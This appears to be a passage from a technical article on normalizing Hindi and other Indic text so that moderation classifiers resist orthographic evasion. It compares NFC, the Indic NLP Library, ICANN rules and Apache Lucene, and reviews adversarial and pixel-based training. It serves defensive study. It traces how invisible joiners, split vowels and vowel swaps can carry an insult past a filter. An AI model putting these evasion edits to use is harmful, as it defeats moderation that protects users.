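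#### Optional settings

Kunchukuttan leaves riskier changes to the user. One option removes all nuktas, which defeats perturbations that drop or add these dots. It also merges राज़ ("secret") with राज ("rule"), and the insult ज़लील with the compliment जलील. In Bengali, it misspells common words such as হয় ("happens").

Another option simplifies the signs for English vowels and changes the candrabindu to an anusvara. It merges बॉल ("ball") with बोल ("speak") and हँस ("laugh") with हंस ("swan").

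The nasal options decide between spellings such as हिन्दी and हिंदी:

| Setting | हिन्दी | हिंदी | अन्य ("other") |
|---|---|---|---|
| `do_nothing` (default) | हिन्दी | हिंदी | अन्य |
| `to_anusvaara_strict` | हिंदी | हिंदी | अन्य |
| `to_anusvaara_relaxed` | हिंदी | हिंदी | अंय |
| `to_nasal_consonants` | हिन्दी | हिन्दी | अन्य |

Every setting except the default would stop an attacker from searching through accepted spellings of "Hindi". The strict setting matches the official spelling and leaves अन्य unchanged, so it seems the best choice for Hindi.

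The Indic NLP Library's normalizer can remove nuktas unintentionally when run from the command line, so its output is worth checking. The project page lists the nukta-removal option as True or False, with False as the default. But the script converts the typed word with Python's `bool` function, which treats any non-empty string as true, so typing `False` removes the nuktas. The nasal setting comes after this argument, so choosing one usually removes the nuktas too. Programs that call the library directly avoid the problem.

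*Unicode Normalization and Grapheme Parsing of Indic Languages* presents a competing normalizer and claims that it is more efficient and effective. The normalizer chooses the encoding with fewer code points, even against Unicode's advice. For ड़, it would choose U+095C, whereas NFC and the Indic NLP Library produce the two-code-point form. A developer therefore has to use the same tool for training data and incoming messages.

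### Rejecting invalid syllables

Another approach is to define which sequences are valid and refuse the rest. ICANN does this for domain names in Devanagari. Its rules, dated December 2020, begin with a list of allowed characters that leaves out joiners, the single code points for dotted letters such as ड़, and the avagraha (ऽ), a sign found in Sanskrit. They then limit what may come before each mark:

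- A vowel sign or a virama must follow a consonant, with or without a nukta.
- A nukta must follow one of nine consonants (क ख ग च छ ज ड ढ फ), the vowel letters आ or ओ, or the signs ा or ो.
- An anusvara, candrabindu or visarga must follow a vowel letter, a consonant, a nukta or a vowel sign.
- A vowel letter must not follow a virama.

These rules reject आ built from अ and ा, because the vowel sign has no consonant before it. They also reject the three-part ई, a घ built from a half-form and a stem, and doubled vowel signs, nuktas and anusvaras. They reject the grave accent and the Gurmukhi lookalike of ठ because neither is on the list.

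The rules allow a nukta after ा and ो because the Santali language uses one there, so they also accept one malformed spelling, बड़ा ("big") with its nukta stored after the ा, which NFC leaves unchanged. ICANN handles this with a separate list of variants, which are strings that people could confuse. The list treats ा with and without a nukta as variants, so once someone has registered one name, nobody can register the other. It also pairs ँ with ॅ plus an anusvara, which covers the identical-looking Hindi and Marathi spellings of टँग. A text filter could likewise convert all variants to one form before it looks up a banned word.

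The rules, like the Bureau of Indian Standards' formula, accept visible edits such as कीताब for किताब ("book"), हिनदी for हिन्दी and बडा for बड़ा.

Rejection also does more harm in conversation than in domain names, where someone can pick another name if the first is rejected. The rules would reject the drawn-out क्यााा ("what"), the transcribed name अ़ली (Ali) and Marathi words that use a joiner for the eyelash *r*. A messaging service would do better to repair what it can and treat the remaining failures as one weak sign of tampering.

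### One message through the pipeline

Suppose someone wants to get the mild insult आप अनाड़ी हैं (*āp anāṛī haĩ*, "you are clumsy") past a filter. They build the आ from अ and ा, insert an invisible joiner after the first letter of अनाड़ी, store ड़ as a single code point, and replace the final long *ī* with a short *i*. The table traces the two altered words.

| Stage | आप | अनाड़ी |
|---|---|---|
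| Normal spelling | U+0906 U+092A | U+0905 U+0928 U+093E U+0921 U+093C U+0940 |
| As sent | U+0905 U+093E U+092A | U+0905 U+200D U+0928 U+093E U+095C U+093F |
| After NFC | no change | U+0905 U+200D U+0928 U+093E U+0921 U+093C U+093F |
| After the Indic NLP Library | no change | U+0905 U+0928 U+093E U+0921 U+093C U+093F |
| After replacing "Do Not Use" sequences | U+0906 U+092A | no change |
| Syllable check | accepted | accepted |

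NFC splits the ड़, the library deletes the joiner, and the "Do Not Use" table restores आ. The second word still ends in U+093F instead of U+0940, so the classifier receives अनाड़ि. Every syllable in it is valid, and a Hindi speaker would probably not notice the mistake.

The order of the steps matters. If the syllable check had run first, it would have rejected the message because of the split आ, the joiner and the single code point, any of which could come from an innocent writer's software or typing habits. It would still have missed the vowel swap.

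### Spelling correction

Correcting अनाड़ि to अनाड़ी takes some knowledge of Hindi. A simple corrector looks up each word in a dictionary and replaces unknown words with the closest entry. It misses edits that produce another real word, such as दीन ("poor") for दिन ("day"). A corrector that considers the whole sentence could catch some of these edits, but it would also have more chances to change a correct word.

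Correct words can be missing from the dictionary too. A Hindi corrector might change the colloquial धरम ("religion") to धर्म, or the Marathi कवी ("poet") to the Hindi spelling कवि. It might also change unusual personal names. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, note that people respell words on purpose for cultural or stylistic reasons, and that dialect spellings remain intelligible. Slang insults are often absent from dictionaries, so a corrector could replace one with a harmless word, hiding the insult as the attacker intended.

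Search engines merge the likely spellings of a word so that they don't have to choose the right one. Apache Lucene, an open-source search library, has a Hindi normalizer that replaces long *i* and *u* signs with short ones, *ai* with *e* and *au* with *o*. It deletes nuktas, viramas and joiners, and changes both the candrabindu and न with a virama to an anusvara. The table compares it with the other tools. "Merged" means that the original and the edited word end up the same.

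| Edit | NFC | Indic NLP Library, default | ICANN's rules | Apache Lucene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ड़ stored as one code point | merged | merged | rejected | merged, without the dot |
| virama stored before the nukta | merged | missed | rejected | merged, without either mark |
| आ built from अ and ा | missed | missed | rejected | missed |
| joiner added | missed | merged | rejected | merged |
| किताब to कीताब | missed | missed | accepted | merged |
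| क्षमा to कषमा | missed | missed | accepted | merged |
| हिन्दी to हिनदी | missed | missed | accepted | missed |
| बड़ा to बडा | missed | missed | accepted | merged |

Apache Lucene does not match हिनदी to हिन्दी because it turns the न् of हिन्दी into an anusvara but leaves the न of हिनदी, which has no virama, unchanged. It does not match the split form of आ (अ followed by ा) to आ because it shortens the letter आ to अ but keeps the sign ा.

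The normalizer also merges दिन with दीन, कि ("that") with की ("of"), and कर्म ("deed") with क्रम ("order"). In a search engine this mostly adds a few irrelevant results. A classifier trained on the merged text permanently loses the distinctions, as with accent stripping. As a compromise, the developer can give the classifier the original message and use the merged form only to look up banned words. The developer would still have to review the extra matches, since जलील would now match ज़लील.

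### Adversarial training

A developer can add altered examples, with their original labels, to the training data instead of cleaning the text. The only figures for an Indic language here come from Ahmed and colleagues' Bangla sentiment study. They trained each of five models in three ways, adding paraphrases, back-translations, or examples from all the attack types. The table shows the average attack success rate after each kind of training.

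| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all types did best or tied for best against every attack, but the gains were small. Compared with training on paraphrases, it lowered the success rate of BAE, the strongest attack, by 4.5 points, but BAE still flipped about half of the correct answers. Models trained on paraphrases resisted paraphrases slightly less well than models trained on back-translations. Each setting had only one training run, so gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

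These figures do not show how much adversarial training helped, because the study has no matching results for the same models without it. Ahmed and colleagues say they are still running that test.

None of their attacks targets vowel signs, viramas or nuktas, so a developer worried about misspellings such as कीताब for किताब would have to generate them and train on them. This could work well for the swaps in the training data but do little for others. The developer should at least discard edits that produce dictionary words, because replacing दिन with दीन and keeping the label teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

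### Models that read text as images

Some models read text as an image instead of as code points, so two encodings of बड़ा give them the same input if the font draws both alike. In principle this removes every invisible edit, including those that NFC misses, without a list of rules.

In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a text-generating model on images of text in eight languages, all European or East Asian. They tested it by replacing letters in English prompts with Unicode lookalikes. With 10% of letters replaced, the MIXAR models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for two models that use tokenizers. On a question-answering test with 20% of letters replaced, the largest MIXAR model answered 11.4% of questions correctly, down from 34.6% on clean text. The tokenizer-based models scored 8.0% and 4.2%.

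These results show an advantage on English lookalikes, but they are weak evidence about Indic marks because MIXAR barely handles Indic languages. On a Hindi classification test with unaltered text, its six versions scored between 16.3% and 24.0%, while a tokenizer-based model trained on the same languages scored 23.0%.

Yang and colleagues drew each word as a separate picture and tested altered text only in English. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. With half the characters replaced, it rose from 139 to 485 for their model and from 269 to 79,457 for an ordinary one. They assumed the altered sentence would split into the same tokens as the clean one, but they acknowledge that it usually would not. In Hindi, a new split could separate a vowel sign from its consonant, and the software would then draw the sign alone, probably on a dotted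 circle.

Hu and colleagues report that MIXAR's performance drops sharply on text in fonts it was not trained on. If the reader's phone and the developer's image use different fonts, a non-joiner that changes nothing on the phone could also break a conjunct in the image.

Visible edits still change the image that an image-based model reads. Such a model might tolerate the small curl that separates रुपया ("rupee") from रूपया, but that tolerance could also make it harder to tell मेल ("agreement") from मैल ("dirt"). PIXEL-M4, an earlier image-based model, is a better candidate than MIXAR for testing such pairs because its four training languages included Hindi, but Hu and colleagues compare the two models only on unaltered text in five other languages.
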